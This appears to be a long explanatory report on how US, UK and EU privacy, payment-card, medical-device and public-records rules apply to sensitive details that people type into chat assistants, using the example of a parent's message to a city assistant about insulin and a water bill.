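1. Is the operator a covered entity, HIPAA's term for the health plans, clearinghouses and care providers that the law binds directly? If so, HIPAA applies to identifiable health information in the chat.
2. Does the operator handle the conversation on behalf of a covered entity? If so, it is a business associate, HIPAA's term for a contractor, and needs a business associate agreement that limits what it may do with the information.
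3. If neither, does the product work as a personal health record? If so, the operator must report breaches under the Health Breach Notification Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.
4. What has the operator promised, and where do its users live? The FTC can act against deceptive promises, and some states protect health data that HIPAA leaves out.

A city can easily misjudge whether it is a covered entity under HIPAA. Many American cities run ambulances or clinics, and a city that bills insurers electronically for them is covered. HIPAA lets such a city declare itself a hybrid entity and list the departments that do health work, so that the rules bind only those departments. Without that declaration, the whole city is a covered entity, including its water office. An auditor should ask to see the declaration before reading anything about the chatbot.

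Whether a company is a business associate depends on the work it does, so it can't avoid that status by leaving the agreement unsigned. The US Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, says in its scenarios for app developers that a firm running a patient portal for a hospital is a business associate (HHS, 2016). In its cloud guidance from the same year, the department says the same of a company that stores encrypted records it can't read. The exception for companies that only transmit information, such as telephone companies, is narrow and doesn't cover a model provider that processes a message to write a reply. A hospital therefore needs an agreement with the provider before any patient uses the assistant. The large AI companies sign such agreements for some business products but not for ordinary consumer accounts, so a nurse who pastes a patient's note into a personal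 account has disclosed it to a company with no agreement.

HIPAA is harder to apply to visitors who haven't logged in, because it protects only information that can identify someone. In 2024 a federal court in Texas struck down HHS's view that a device address combined with a visit to a public page about an illness could count as protected information. A typed message reveals much more than a page visit because the visitor states the illness, but HIPAA may not protect "my son's insulin ran out" if the hospital can't connect it with anybody.

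### The rules outside HIPAA

The Health Breach Notification Rule covers companies that hold people's health records but fall outside HIPAA. The FTC's policy statement *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021) interprets it broadly. An app commits a breach if it shares health information without the user's authorisation, even if no hacker is involved. The rule applies to apps that can draw information from several sources, even if only one supplies health information. The FTC's example is an app that gets blood sugar readings from the user and dates from the phone's calendar. The agency first enforced the rule in 2023, against the drug discount company GoodRx.

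The FTC amended its *Health Breach Notification Rule* in 2024, and the rule now contains much of that reading. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the rule counts developers of health apps as "health care providers" and covers health information that a company infers from other data.

A general-purpose chat assistant linked to a user's calendar and fitness tracker easily meets the requirement that the record draw on several sources. It is less clear whether the developer offers a health service or keeps the record primarily for the user. A company that sells an assistant for general use can fairly argue that it hasn't made a health app. That argument is much weaker when the assistant has a separate space for medical records, as ChatGPT now does. The rule's wording leaves open whether it covers a remark about insulin in an ordinary chat.

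The FTC can act against deceptive practices involving any kind of data. In 2023 the agency alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling company, had promised to keep users' health information private and then passed data about them to Facebook and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp had also displayed a HIPAA badge although no government agency had reviewed its practices. It agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. This power is harder to use against a company that makes few promises about privacy. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it then has to show substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid.

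Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 comes closest to a general rule for what people type. It protects personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health, including facts a company infers, and it applies to businesses of any size. A company may collect the data only with consent or as far as necessary to provide something the consumer has asked for. Answering the parent's question meets the necessity test, but training the next model on it doesn't, on any ordinary meaning of "necessary", so the company would need consent for that. Consumers can sue under the state's consumer protection law. Nevada has a similar act but gives consumers no right to sue.

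Washington's act excludes government agencies, contractors who process data for them, people acting as employees, and information that HIPAA already protects. No federal law fills the remaining gaps. However, Johnson (2026) reports in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee* that a Senate committee has advanced a bill for HIPAA-like rules on data from health apps and wearable devices.

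### One sentence in five settings

The table follows "My son's insulin ran out" through five American assistants. In each, the operator can connect the message with the parent's account.

| Who runs the assistant | Law that applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | HIPAA, with the hospital as covered entity and the model's provider as business associate | Sign an agreement with the provider; secure the log; get authorisation before using the message for marketing |
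| Health insurer | HIPAA, with the insurer as a health plan | The same, and limit staff to the information their task needs |
| Employer | Usually not HIPAA; the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), for employers with at least 15 staff | Keep the message confidential and out of the personnel file; don't use it in decisions about the job |
| Consumer chatbot company | FTC law on deception; perhaps the Health Breach Notification Rule; state laws such as Washington's | Keep privacy promises; in Washington, get consent for uses beyond answering; report unauthorised sharing if the breach rule applies |
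| City | Usually none of these; state law on public bodies | Check whether the city has declared itself a hybrid entity; follow state rules on records and data breaches |

HIPAA doesn't cover employment records that an organization holds as an employer, even if it is a hospital. However, GINA treats a relative's illness as genetic information about the employee, because family history helps to predict disease. The law forbids employers to request such information, but the regulations excuse a manager who learns it inadvertently, for example in casual conversation or an unsolicited email. The excuse doesn't extend to probing follow-up questions, such as whether anyone else in the family has the condition. This is one of the few American rules written with unsolicited disclosure in mind, and it fits chat assistants well. An employer's assistant can lawfully receive an unprompted mention of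 a relative's illness, but the employer risks breaking the law if the assistant then asks about the family. If the assistant handles claims for the company's own health plan, HIPAA binds the plan, and the company must keep the claims information away from managers.

An American city has the fewest duties specific to health, even though residents have less choice about dealing with it than with a chatbot company. Washington's 2023 act lets someone who mentions insulin to a consumer chatbot sue over misuse of that information, but not someone who mentions it to the water office. A city that wants to offer similar protection has to write it into its own policy and its contract with the provider.

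### What users believe about HIPAA

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* is a 2025 study based on 21 semi-structured interviews with Americans who use general-purpose chatbots for mental health. Participants took a chatbot's apparent empathy as a sign that somebody was accountable for the conversation. Some mistakenly believed that HIPAA protected the conversation as it would one with a licensed therapist. The researchers use the term "intangible vulnerability" to describe how people worried less about emotional disclosures than about financial details or their location.

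Twenty-one interviews can't show how common the belief is, and people who already use chatbots for support may be more trusting than others. But the mistake is easy to understand, because users are typing what they would tell a therapist, often in the same words. Whether HIPAA applies depends on a fact about the recipient that the conversation doesn't reveal. HIPAA may not cover a therapist either if they take only cash and send no electronic claims.

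Users' mistaken belief that HIPAA covers their chats creates a legal risk for the provider as well as an ethical one. The FTC looks at the impression a company gives, and a "HIPAA-compliant" badge on a consumer chatbot would encourage that belief, even if the company means only that its data centre meets HIPAA's security standards. A short statement when someone mentions an illness would help more than a paragraph in the privacy policy, though warnings don't reliably change what people type.

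Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots covers a generative AI system if the supplier represents that it can provide therapy, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The law bars suppliers from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information, with a few exceptions. A general assistant that behaves enough like a therapist can be covered even if it was never advertised as one. Utah's test fits the misunderstanding in the interviews better than HIPAA's does, but suppliers can't be sure what a court will consider reasonable.

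### When a record moves to an app

People can also give an assistant their medical records, and a new federal rule will make that easier. HHS published its changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. They take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The review reports HHS's reasoning that existing standards could limit or discourage people's access to their records and hinder the coordination of care. Providers and health plans must comply by 19 July 2027, according to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, an investment newsletter. They will then have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a request for records, with one possible 30-day extension.

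Providers can't charge patients for viewing or downloading electronic records through a portal or a personal health application. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) describes these applications as directed by the consumer and not managed by a covered entity or business associate, such as the tools in Medicare's app library. According to HIPAA Path's *HIPAA 15-Day Access Rule*, a provider has to send records to an app only if it can produce them in the form the app needs.

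The rule separates apps that people use for themselves from products that act for a healthcare organisation. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) notes that the distinction matters because one technology company can offer both. In HHS's 2016 scenarios, a developer that runs a health record app for an insurer is a business associate for that version. If it also sells a version directly to the public, it isn't a business associate for that one, provided it keeps the two sets of data apart. In the law firm Fenwick's example of a product that acts for a care provider, a doctor hires a developer to monitor patients and tells a patient to download its app, and the patient's entries go straight into the doctor's records.

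Suppose the boy with diabetes is eight. His parent can normally exercise his right to see his records, and might use the hospital's assistant to read his clinic notes. Or the parent might download the notes and give them to a consumer chatbot, which could run on the same model and look much the same.

| | Assistant acting for the hospital | Assistant acting for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on using the record | HIPAA and the business associate agreement | The company's terms, FTC law and state law |
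| Training the provider's model | Only as HIPAA and the agreement allow | If the terms allow it, subject to consent rules such as Washington's |
| Responsibility for a later leak | The hospital may be liable under HIPAA | The hospital isn't liable under HIPAA |
| Hospital's control | It chooses the company and negotiates the contract | It can't refuse the transfer because it distrusts the company |

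The row on leaks follows guidance from HHS (2019), and the point about refusing a transfer comes from Mondaq, which summarised HHS's answers to common questions at the time. HHS said that HIPAA doesn't restrict what a patient's chosen app does with a record received under the right of access. HHS's *Does HIPAA require a covered entity or its EHR system developer to* adds that whether the parties need an agreement depends on their relationship, so passing on a record at the patient's request doesn't make the app's developer a business associate.

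All of this guidance predates the new rule. A notice on HHS's *The access right, health apps, & APIs* also limits the guidance to what is consistent with *Ciox Health v. Azar*, a 2020 court ruling that narrowed patients' right to have records sent to third parties. HIPAA Path reports that under the new rule, the right to direct records to another person still covers only electronic information in an electronic health record.

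After the transfer, HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy, and the family's copy gets whatever protection the company's terms and state law provide. Some apps accept further obligations by contract. For example, apps that retrieve records through TEFCA, the national network for exchanging health information, must meet its privacy and security terms. But a file that a parent downloads and then uploads to a chatbot doesn't pass through that network.

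Many patients will still be better off if their records can move freely. Kristen Valdes, who runs the health data company b.well, told a conference in November that she had dealt with more than 40 patient portals for a daughter with a rare disease. She blamed one dangerous episode on systems that hadn't shared a warning about her daughter's treatment. Keeping records under HIPAA does a family little good if no doctor can see all of them or the family can't understand them.

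The objection is that people lose HIPAA's protection by exercising a HIPAA right, and probably don't notice. This would be a strong reason to require a clear warning at the time of the transfer, but a weak reason to let hospitals block it, since a hospital could use privacy as an excuse to hold on to its patients. HIPAA Path advises providers to decide what to tell patients about the limits of the provider's responsibility after the data leave. It also notes that checking requests can be difficult because the rule doesn't specifically confirm that a hospital may contact a patient to ask whether they really requested a transfer to a particular app.

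Another change, which Gayed points to, lets covered entities disclose health information without the patient's authorisation to social services agencies and community organisations that help to coordinate an individual's care. A clinic could use it to tell a city's social workers that a family was struggling to afford insulin. Few people would object to that disclosure, but if the city isn't bound by HIPAA, the law no longer protects the information once the city has it. It is also doubtful whether a billing team that grants allowances counts as a social services agency. The clinic should settle that before it sends anything, and the city should store what it receives where the assistant can't access it.

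### Intended use and the disclaimer

Privacy law governs what happens to the parent's sentence, while medical device law governs the reply. In the United States, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other medical purposes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines intended use as the objective intent of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent can include labels, adverts, sales staff's statements to customers, and the product's design. A 2021 amendment clarified that a company's knowledge that healthcare providers use its device in an unapproved way doesn't, on its own, create a new intended use. The amendment mentions only healthcare providers, but the same reasoning helps a chatbot company that knows millions of people ask about symptoms.

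Whether software that calculates insulin doses needs FDA clearance depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Companies must get clearance before selling a dedicated insulin dose calculator. A general-purpose assistant can do the same arithmetic if a parent types in a child's blood sugar reading and the carbohydrates in a meal, but it doesn't need clearance because its maker offers it for general use rather than for dosing. The risk to the child doesn't depend on how the maker describes the product.

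Since 2016 American law has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as medical devices. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exclusion, relaxing its treatment of software that gives a doctor a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The exclusion is for tools used by health professionals, who must be able to check the basis of the advice themselves, so it doesn't cover a dosing assistant sold to parents. The FDA's 2022 policy on software functions is more relevant to patients. Under that policy, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against low-risk software that helps people manage a condition without suggesting specific treatment. A reminder to reorder insulin would normally fit the policy, but advice to take half a dose wouldn't.

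A line such as "not medical advice" is evidence of what the maker intends and is worth including if true, but it carries less weight when the rest of the evidence contradicts it. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to the fitness-band maker WHOOP about a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP regarded it as a wellness feature, but the agency considered estimating blood pressure to be inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. The FDA's revised wellness guidance of January 2026 then accepted some such estimates, if the company offers them only for wellness and meets other conditions. The same feature can therefore become more or less likely to count as a device when the agency changes its view of what the maker's purpose must be.

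A company's marketing can be evidence of its general assistant's purpose. OpenAI's launch event for GPT-5 in August 2025 included a patient who had used ChatGPT to understand a cancer diagnosis. The presentation probably didn't make ChatGPT a medical device, because helping someone understand a diagnosis isn't the same as making one. But a company that repeatedly promotes its assistant with medical stories will find it harder to rely on a disclaimer that the assistant has no medical purpose.

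EU law reaches much the same result but relies more on the manufacturer's documents. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the intended purpose is the one given in the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional materials and clinical evaluation. According to the preamble, general-purpose software isn't a medical device even when people use it in a healthcare setting. Once a manufacturer claims a medical purpose, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an independent body before sale. Since promotional materials are part of the definition, a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't cancel a medical claim in an advert. In both systems, a disclaimer also doesn't change privacy duties, and it won't necessarily defeat a negligence claim if a wrong dose injures somebody.

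The city's disclaimer should describe what the assistant actually does. If it says the assistant gives no medical advice, the assistant has to decline the question about half a dose and tell the parent how to get urgent help. Directing someone to an emergency service is very different from diagnosis and is very unlikely to make the city's software a medical device. A hospital that puts the same general model behind a button marked "Ask about your insulin dose" has declared a medical use that the model's provider never declared. The regulator may then consider the hospital the manufacturer, and the provider's disclaimer won't protect the hospital.

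## Card numbers and public records in chat logs

PCI DSS applies to the card number in the parent's message whoever receives it, while American health law's protection of the mention of insulin depends on the recipient. Most organisations must comply with PCI DSS because of a contract with their acquirer, the bank that handles their card payments, not because of a statute. The city's main difficulty is finding every place the number has gone. It also can't simply delete the message, because it may be a public record.

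### How one number spreads

The current version of the standard is 4.0.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). The big card companies set up the Council to write it. The full card number triggers most of the requirements. They apply to the "cardholder data environment", which is the systems, people and processes that store, process or transmit card data, plus any system with an unrestricted connection to them. They also apply to systems that could affect the data's security, such as a login server. If the city's network has no internal barriers, the requirements apply to all of it.

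The parent's number travels further than the parent is likely to imagine.

| Where the number goes | Why that system comes into scope | How the city can keep the number out |
|---|---|---|
| Web server and assistant software | They process and transmit the number | Mask it in the resident's browser |
| Model provider | It receives readable text | Mask the number before forwarding the message |
| Chat log | It stores the number | Write only the masked message |
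| Backups of the log | They store more copies, often for longer | The same |
| Laptop of a reviewer checking a sample | It displays the number and may save it | The same, plus a ban on downloads |
| Billing database on the same open network | It has an unrestricted connection, though it never holds the number | Separate the networks |

A language model usually keeps nothing between replies, so the chat software sends the whole conversation again with each new message. If the parent asks nine more questions after typing the number, the provider receives the number ten times.

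PCI DSS may exclude companies that hold encrypted card data but can't decrypt it. A model provider can't use this exclusion, because it has to read a message to answer it. If the city shares card numbers with the provider, it must add the provider to its list of service providers, get written acknowledgement that the provider is responsible for protecting the card data it holds, and check the provider's compliance status every year. The city can meet that last requirement even if the provider isn't compliant, but if the provider carries out a security measure on the city's behalf and can't show that it works, the city isn't compliant either. The PCI Security Standards Council published further guidance on these relationships in November 2026 (Malone, 2026, *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Understanding PCI DSS Third-Party Service Providers*). For an assistant meant to answer questions about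 bins and bills, it is easier to stop sending card numbers than to meet these requirements.

### Numbers nobody asked for

Article 9 of the GDPR has no exception for sensitive data that arrive uninvited, but PCI DSS does provide for uninvited card numbers. An organisation that accidentally receives one through a channel not meant for card data can either bring the channel into scope and secure it to the full standard, or securely delete the data and take measures to prevent people from using the channel that way again. One pasted number therefore needn't bring the assistant into scope permanently. The city already has a payment page, so it should choose deletion.

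The PCI Security Standards Council's 2012 answer, *What should a merchant do if cardholder data is accidentally received*, advises staff not to send the card number back when they reply to a customer's email. They should remove it first or contact the customer another way. An assistant can make the same mistake by repeating the full number when it confirms which card the customer means, or by leaving the number in the chat history that is sent to the provider with the next question.

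The city loses the benefit of this provision if its assistant asks for the number. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Are entities allowed to request that cardholder data be provided* (2025) confirms that an organisation may request card data by chat, but the channel and its related systems must then meet every applicable requirement. A model might ask "Which card would you like to use?" even if nobody programmed it to. The city should instruct the assistant to answer any mention of payment with a link to the payment page, and test whether it does.

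The city assumes that residents will type about 100 card numbers a month into the chat. The standard doesn't set a limit on how many can arrive by accident before the chat counts as a payment channel, and an assessor could reasonably object that measures that let in 100 a month aren't preventing anything. The city can reply that nobody can stop people from typing the numbers, and that its software removes them before anything saves them. The acquirer and the card companies decide whether that is good enough, so the city should get the acquirer's answer in writing before launch.

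### What the standard requires of a chat log

An organisation must confirm its scope at least once a year and after any significant change. It must identify every place that stores, processes or transmits card data, including backups and places outside its defined environment, and justify excluding other systems. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests searching for card numbers in unexpected places such as error logs. Connecting an assistant to water accounts would reasonably count as a significant change, so the city should search soon after launch.

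An organisation that deletes chats quickly can undercount card numbers if it searches for them only once a year. If the city keeps conversations for a day and receives 1,200 card numbers a year, a search on any given date will find about three. If its backups hold 90 days of logs, searching those will find about 300. The city needs to search its backups and also count card numbers as they arrive.

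Organisations may keep card numbers only as long as legal, regulatory or business needs require, and must check every three months that they have deleted any numbers kept past that limit. The ordinary delete function in most operating systems isn't enough, because someone can still recover the file.

The rule is stricter for security codes, the three or four digits that shops ask for when the card isn't present. An organisation mustn't store the code after authorisation, when the merchant learns whether the payment has gone through. This applies even if the code is encrypted or the card number is absent. The standard lets organisations meet many requirements by methods of their own design, but not this one.

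This rule is hard to apply to a chat that takes no payments. If the parent types the code and then pays on the payment page, the chat software receives no signal that the payment was authorised. If the parent gives up, there is no authorisation, so the rule sets no time for deletion. The provision on accidental data covers both cases because it applies to security codes as well as card numbers. The safest design never writes a code to disk, but three digits on their own are hard for software to recognise as a code.

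The standard also requires strong encryption for card numbers sent by messaging, such as chat, email or text message. A chat window on a properly encrypted website can meet this requirement, but an ordinary text message can't. A city that lets residents text its assistant will receive some card numbers over a channel it can't secure.

Requirement 12.10.7, mandatory since 31 March 2025, is the most useful for a deployer. An organisation must have a procedure ready for the day it finds a stored card number where it didn't expect one. Staff must:

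- decide whether to delete the number or move it into a protected system
- find out whether a security code is with it
- trace where it came from and how it got there
- fix the leak or gap in the process

Most purpose-bound rules depend on an organisation's record of what data it holds and where. This one allows for mistakes in that record, and its guidance lists users' behaviour as a possible cause. A city could write a similar procedure for health details, although no rule requires one in this form.

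The requirement suits rare events, however, and the city expects 1,200 a year. Tracing them would take 600 hours a year at half an hour each. The procedure applies to stored numbers, so a number that software masks before storage doesn't trigger it. Staff can then investigate only the numbers that the software missed.

The only obligation in the PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, published in September 2025, is that AI systems must meet whichever of the Council's requirements apply to them. The document also advises organisations to keep unsecured card data and users' passwords out of AI systems, and to consider payment tokens or single-use card numbers where an AI system has to handle payments. Where possible, they should also log enough to audit the prompts that led to an answer. Followed literally, the logging advice would preserve the card numbers that organisations are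 told to keep out. Masking card numbers before prompts reach the model removes most of this conflict, because the audit log then contains exactly what the model received. But if the filter misses a number, it is stored in a log that the city may be keeping longer than any other. The next version of PCI DSS may deal with this, as the Council's *Request for Comments*, from June 2026, invited suggestions on how the standard could support AI.

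### When a chat is a public record

The payment rules all favour keeping less data, but a public body must also check whether the law requires it to keep the message. Under the US Federal Records Act, that depends on the material's purpose. A record is information in any format that an agency makes or receives in connection with public business and preserves, or should preserve, as evidence of its activities or because the information itself is valuable.

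The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memo that Government Executive (2026) dates to 21 August, applies this definition to prompts and replies. Whether they are records depends on whether the agency relies on them in a decision, circulates them, uses them for official business or saves them in an agency system. Using an AI platform isn't enough by itself. In one of the memo's examples, an employee questions a chatbot for a white paper, changes topic, and never uses or shares the answers. Her chat is probably not a record, even though she switched on the feature that saves her history. In another example, a security team captures an employee's AI history for an investigation, and the history becomes a record. An agency may also decide that staff who use AI to search for documents must file their prompts as evidence of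 how they searched.

The memo is about employees, whereas a resident who messages a city assistant is writing to the government, and the assistant replies on the government's behalf. By the memo's tests, the parent's message becomes a record if it leads to a decision about a medical allowance. A question about bin day that nobody uses again is much less likely to count as one. Agencies can destroy even a federal record as soon as they have no more use for it if it is "transitory", meaning that they need it for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial obligations.

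Federal law doesn't bind cities, and state laws can be broader. Washington State's Public Records Act covers any writing about the conduct of government that a state or local agency prepares, owns, uses or retains, whatever its physical form and whether or not it deserves preservation. JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide*, written for the state's ports, reports the State Archivist's view that prompts as well as outputs could be public records. MRSC, which supports local governments in Washington, dates that advice to June 2024. How long an agency keeps a message depends on its content and function, and prompts are unlikely to need keeping for their own sake. So a chat can be a public record that anyone may request, even if the agency is free to delete it soon.

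The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers public bodies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, applies to information rather than records. People can request information "recorded in any form" that an authority holds for its own business, including information that another body holds on its behalf. A council therefore can't refuse a request just because the log is on the provider's computers. The National Archives is more lenient on this point, since it doesn't assume that an agency has received chats that ChatGPT or Claude merely retains.

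The UK Act gives people access to records that exist but doesn't set how long authorities must keep them. After a request arrives, an authority may still let routine deletion remove a chat, but deleting it to avoid disclosure is a crime. Washington's law is stricter. If someone requests a record that is due for destruction, the agency must keep it until it has dealt with the request. A Washington city that deletes chats after a day therefore needs a way to stop the deletion within hours.

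### Chat logs that officials have released

In March 2025 *New Scientist* used the UK Freedom of Information Act to obtain ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. His department released prompts and answers from his official use. He had asked why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what "antimatter", "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. None of this was damaging, but it showed the public a minister's half-formed questions, which he would probably otherwise have asked an aide, leaving no record.

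The releases in Washington State were much larger. The broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX requested the ChatGPT histories of city staff, and in August 2025 they reported on thousands of pages from Everett and Bellingham. Staff had used the chatbot for emails to residents, speeches, social media posts and policy research. ChatGPT had generated part of a letter from Bellingham's mayor supporting a grant application by the Lummi Nation.

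Both cases concerned what officials typed, but an official who wants help answering a resident's email usually pastes the email in, so a request for staff chats can also cover what residents wrote. Some of that text is exempt from release. Washington's act exempts card numbers, and the UK Act exempts personal data whose disclosure would breach data protection law. Staff still have to find the exempt passages, which is slow in thousands of pages of free text. If the city has already masked the card numbers, staff don't have to search for those.

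### Orders to keep what users deleted

Lawsuits can override a deletion schedule. In American courts, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information, and its lawyers issue an instruction to stop deleting it, called a litigation hold. If a resident threatens to sue over a disconnected water supply, the city has to keep that resident's chats, but it may struggle to find them if the resident never logged in.

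The best-known order of this kind covered the chats of people who were not involved in the lawsuit. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, including output that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to erase. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round paywalls would be likely to delete their chats to hide it. OpenAI, which normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, objected on privacy grounds, but the district judge upheld the order in June.

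The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT, the Team version, and most business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for universities, and customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already set aside and chats from accounts the publishers had flagged.

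The dispute then moved from keeping chats to handing them over. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case, but the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Unlike a letter to a lawyer, a chat has no legal privilege of its own, so the judges weighed users' privacy as only one consideration. The studies of donated conversations found that chats still contain a good deal of personal information after names are removed.

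Suppose the city's assistant had run on an ordinary business account with OpenAI that summer. The city would have told residents that it deletes chats after a day, while its provider kept copies for four and a half months. At 50,000 conversations a month, the provider would have kept 225,000, of which about 6,750 would mention health and 450 would contain a card number. The city would have done nothing wrong in the lawsuit and had no say in it. The best protection is a contract under which the provider stores nothing. The city should also state in its privacy notice that a court can delay deletion. For a European city, an American court order isn't a legal obligation under the GDPR and doesn't by itself justify keeping residents' data.

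### Deleting the number and keeping the message

Payment staff often learn to delete the whole message. In *PCI Compliance FAQs*, Smithwick and Freeman tell university staff who receive a card number by email to notify the customer and then permanently delete the email, including from the recoverable items folder. A shop can safely do the same. But at a town hall, the deleted email might contain a formal complaint, or the only evidence that a parent had asked for help.

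The legal conflict is narrower than it looks. National, state and local laws override PCI DSS wherever they conflict with it. PCI DSS also allows an organisation to keep a card number for a legal reason, provided the stored number is unreadable. The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply where EU or national law requires the organisation to keep the data. Records law protects evidence of public business, and a card number rarely adds to that evidence. The parent's message, with a security code added here to make the example complete, divides fairly cleanly into evidence of public business and card data.

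| Part of the message | Payment and data protection rules | Records law | What the city does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | Delete, or secure to the full standard | Rarely needs the digits | Replaces it with a note |
| Security code, if the parent adds one | Never keep after authorisation | No evident need for it | Removes it |
| Request to pay the bill | Keep only as long as necessary | May be a short-lived record | Keeps it for the scheduled period |
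| Mention of the son's insulin | Needs an exception for health data | Evidence, if the parent asks for an allowance | Files it with the allowance request, and deletes it elsewhere |

The city should handle the message in this order:

1. Software replaces the card number with "card number removed" before the message reaches the model, the provider or the log.
2. The assistant sends the parent to the payment page without repeating the number.
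3. Staff or software decide whether the redacted message is a record, going by what the city will do with it. If the parent wants an allowance, the message goes into the allowances team's file.
4. The city sets the retention period from its records schedule, and the records store deletes the message on that date.
5. The city deletes the working copy after a day, unless a litigation hold or a pending request covers it.

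Card numbers have to be redacted before filing because records are kept much longer than chats. Suppose the schedule requires the city to keep records for six years. If the city filed every conversation without masking, it would hold 3.6 million conversations and 7,200 card numbers by the end of that time. If it filed only the 2% that are records, it would hold 72,000 conversations and about 144 card numbers. Masking before filing would remove most of those 144, though not any that the filter missed.

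It isn't settled whether masking a card number alters a record. PolicyRisk's *Federal Records Act & Records Management* notes that federal agency heads must report unlawful alteration of records as well as destruction. The city can argue that it never saved the original message, so the redacted version is the record. An archivist could answer that the city received the full message and changed it afterwards. The National Archives' memo doesn't resolve the point. A city that finds a number in a record it has already filed is at greater legal risk, because it is clearly editing a record. It should note who removed the digits, when and why. In either case, the easiest protection is written approval of the practice from the state archivist or the equivalent authority.

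The card number may occasionally matter, for example if a resident claims that the city charged the wrong card. The payment system will normally have a record of the transaction. If it doesn't, the last four digits are usually enough to identify the card. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts shortened numbers as a way to reduce risk where nobody needs the full one.

Lawsuits create the hardest case, because a legal hold may arrive while the masking software is running. The city can fairly argue that it has no duty to preserve something it never stored, but a court could still try to order it to keep the original messages. In 2007 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to preserve user data that had existed only in its servers' temporary memory. Faced with such an order, the city would have to ask the judge to let it keep masking card numbers,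 and PCI DSS would be little help because the law overrides it.

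## Narrowing what the assistant takes in

The city plans to use software that removes the card number from the water bill message before any system stores the number. This is a scoping strategy, a way of limiting which data an assistant receives or which rules and systems apply to the data afterward. A deployer can also warn people, restrict the subjects the assistant will discuss, or send people to a proper form when it needs regulated data, but all four strategies let some data through.

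### Warnings

The easiest measure is to warn users what not to enter. The warning has to be on the screen, because a clause in the terms of service reaches only the people who read it. According to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Google's Gemini is the only assistant studied that displays a prominent warning. It tells users not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see".

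A warning helps an organisation meet its GDPR duty to inform people and counts towards the measures that PCI DSS expects against stray card numbers. It doesn't shift responsibility to the user. It is a small burden on users, but a parent who leaves out medical details as asked may never hear about the medical allowance.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) tested a more forceful kind of warning on ten computer science students. The students worked through tasks such as classifying emails and searching contracts, without knowing the study was about privacy. In the first session they used a copy of ChatGPT, and eight of the ten showed no sign of considering the sensitive details in the material.

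In the second session, when a student pressed send, a panel listed the names, phone numbers, social security numbers and other identifiers in the message and offered to replace them. Of the nine students who tried to send such details, three masked everything on the list, five masked some of it and one masked nothing.

By design, the panel did not flag health or financial details. Only one student looked for them. Four others noticed some, such as a bank account number, or suspected that the list was incomplete, but did nothing about it. A deployer whose panel flags card numbers but not illnesses should expect the same. But the sample is tiny, and the panel flagged every identifier it was meant to find, which real software wouldn't.

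The evidence for a fixed line of text is less encouraging. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), a randomised trial with 502 people, found a large gap between people's awareness of privacy risks and what they disclosed. Penn State's *Interactive apps, AI chatbots promote playfulness, reduce privacy concerns* describes an experiment with 216 people signing up for a simulated fitness app, in which interactive features made people less worried about privacy. *Safety Nudges* (2026) cites earlier research in which users paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings.

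The most favourable figure comes from Netskope, a security company, which reports that 57% of workplace users changed what they were doing after an alert. But Netskope sells this kind of software, and employees monitored by their employer have more reason to comply than residents do.

Practical help seems to work better than advice. In an experiment with 188 people, *Disclose with Care* (2026) found that AI-aided editing significantly reduced the identifying details in chatbot interviews. The city should therefore keep its general warning short and show a specific one only when somebody types what looks like a card number. If someone sends the number anyway, the assistant can tell them that the city has removed it and ask them not to send another. The UK's Government Digital Service does the same at its support desk, according to its *User support privacy notice*.

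### Limits on subjects

A deployer can instruct the model to discuss only certain subjects, or put a separate classifier in front of it to sort messages. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a working assistant that uses the UK government's published guidance to answer questions. A model classifies each message, for instance as a greeting, a request for advice or a question the guidance can answer, and chooses a response accordingly. One filter blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes an answer, and another checks the answer. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope during testing.

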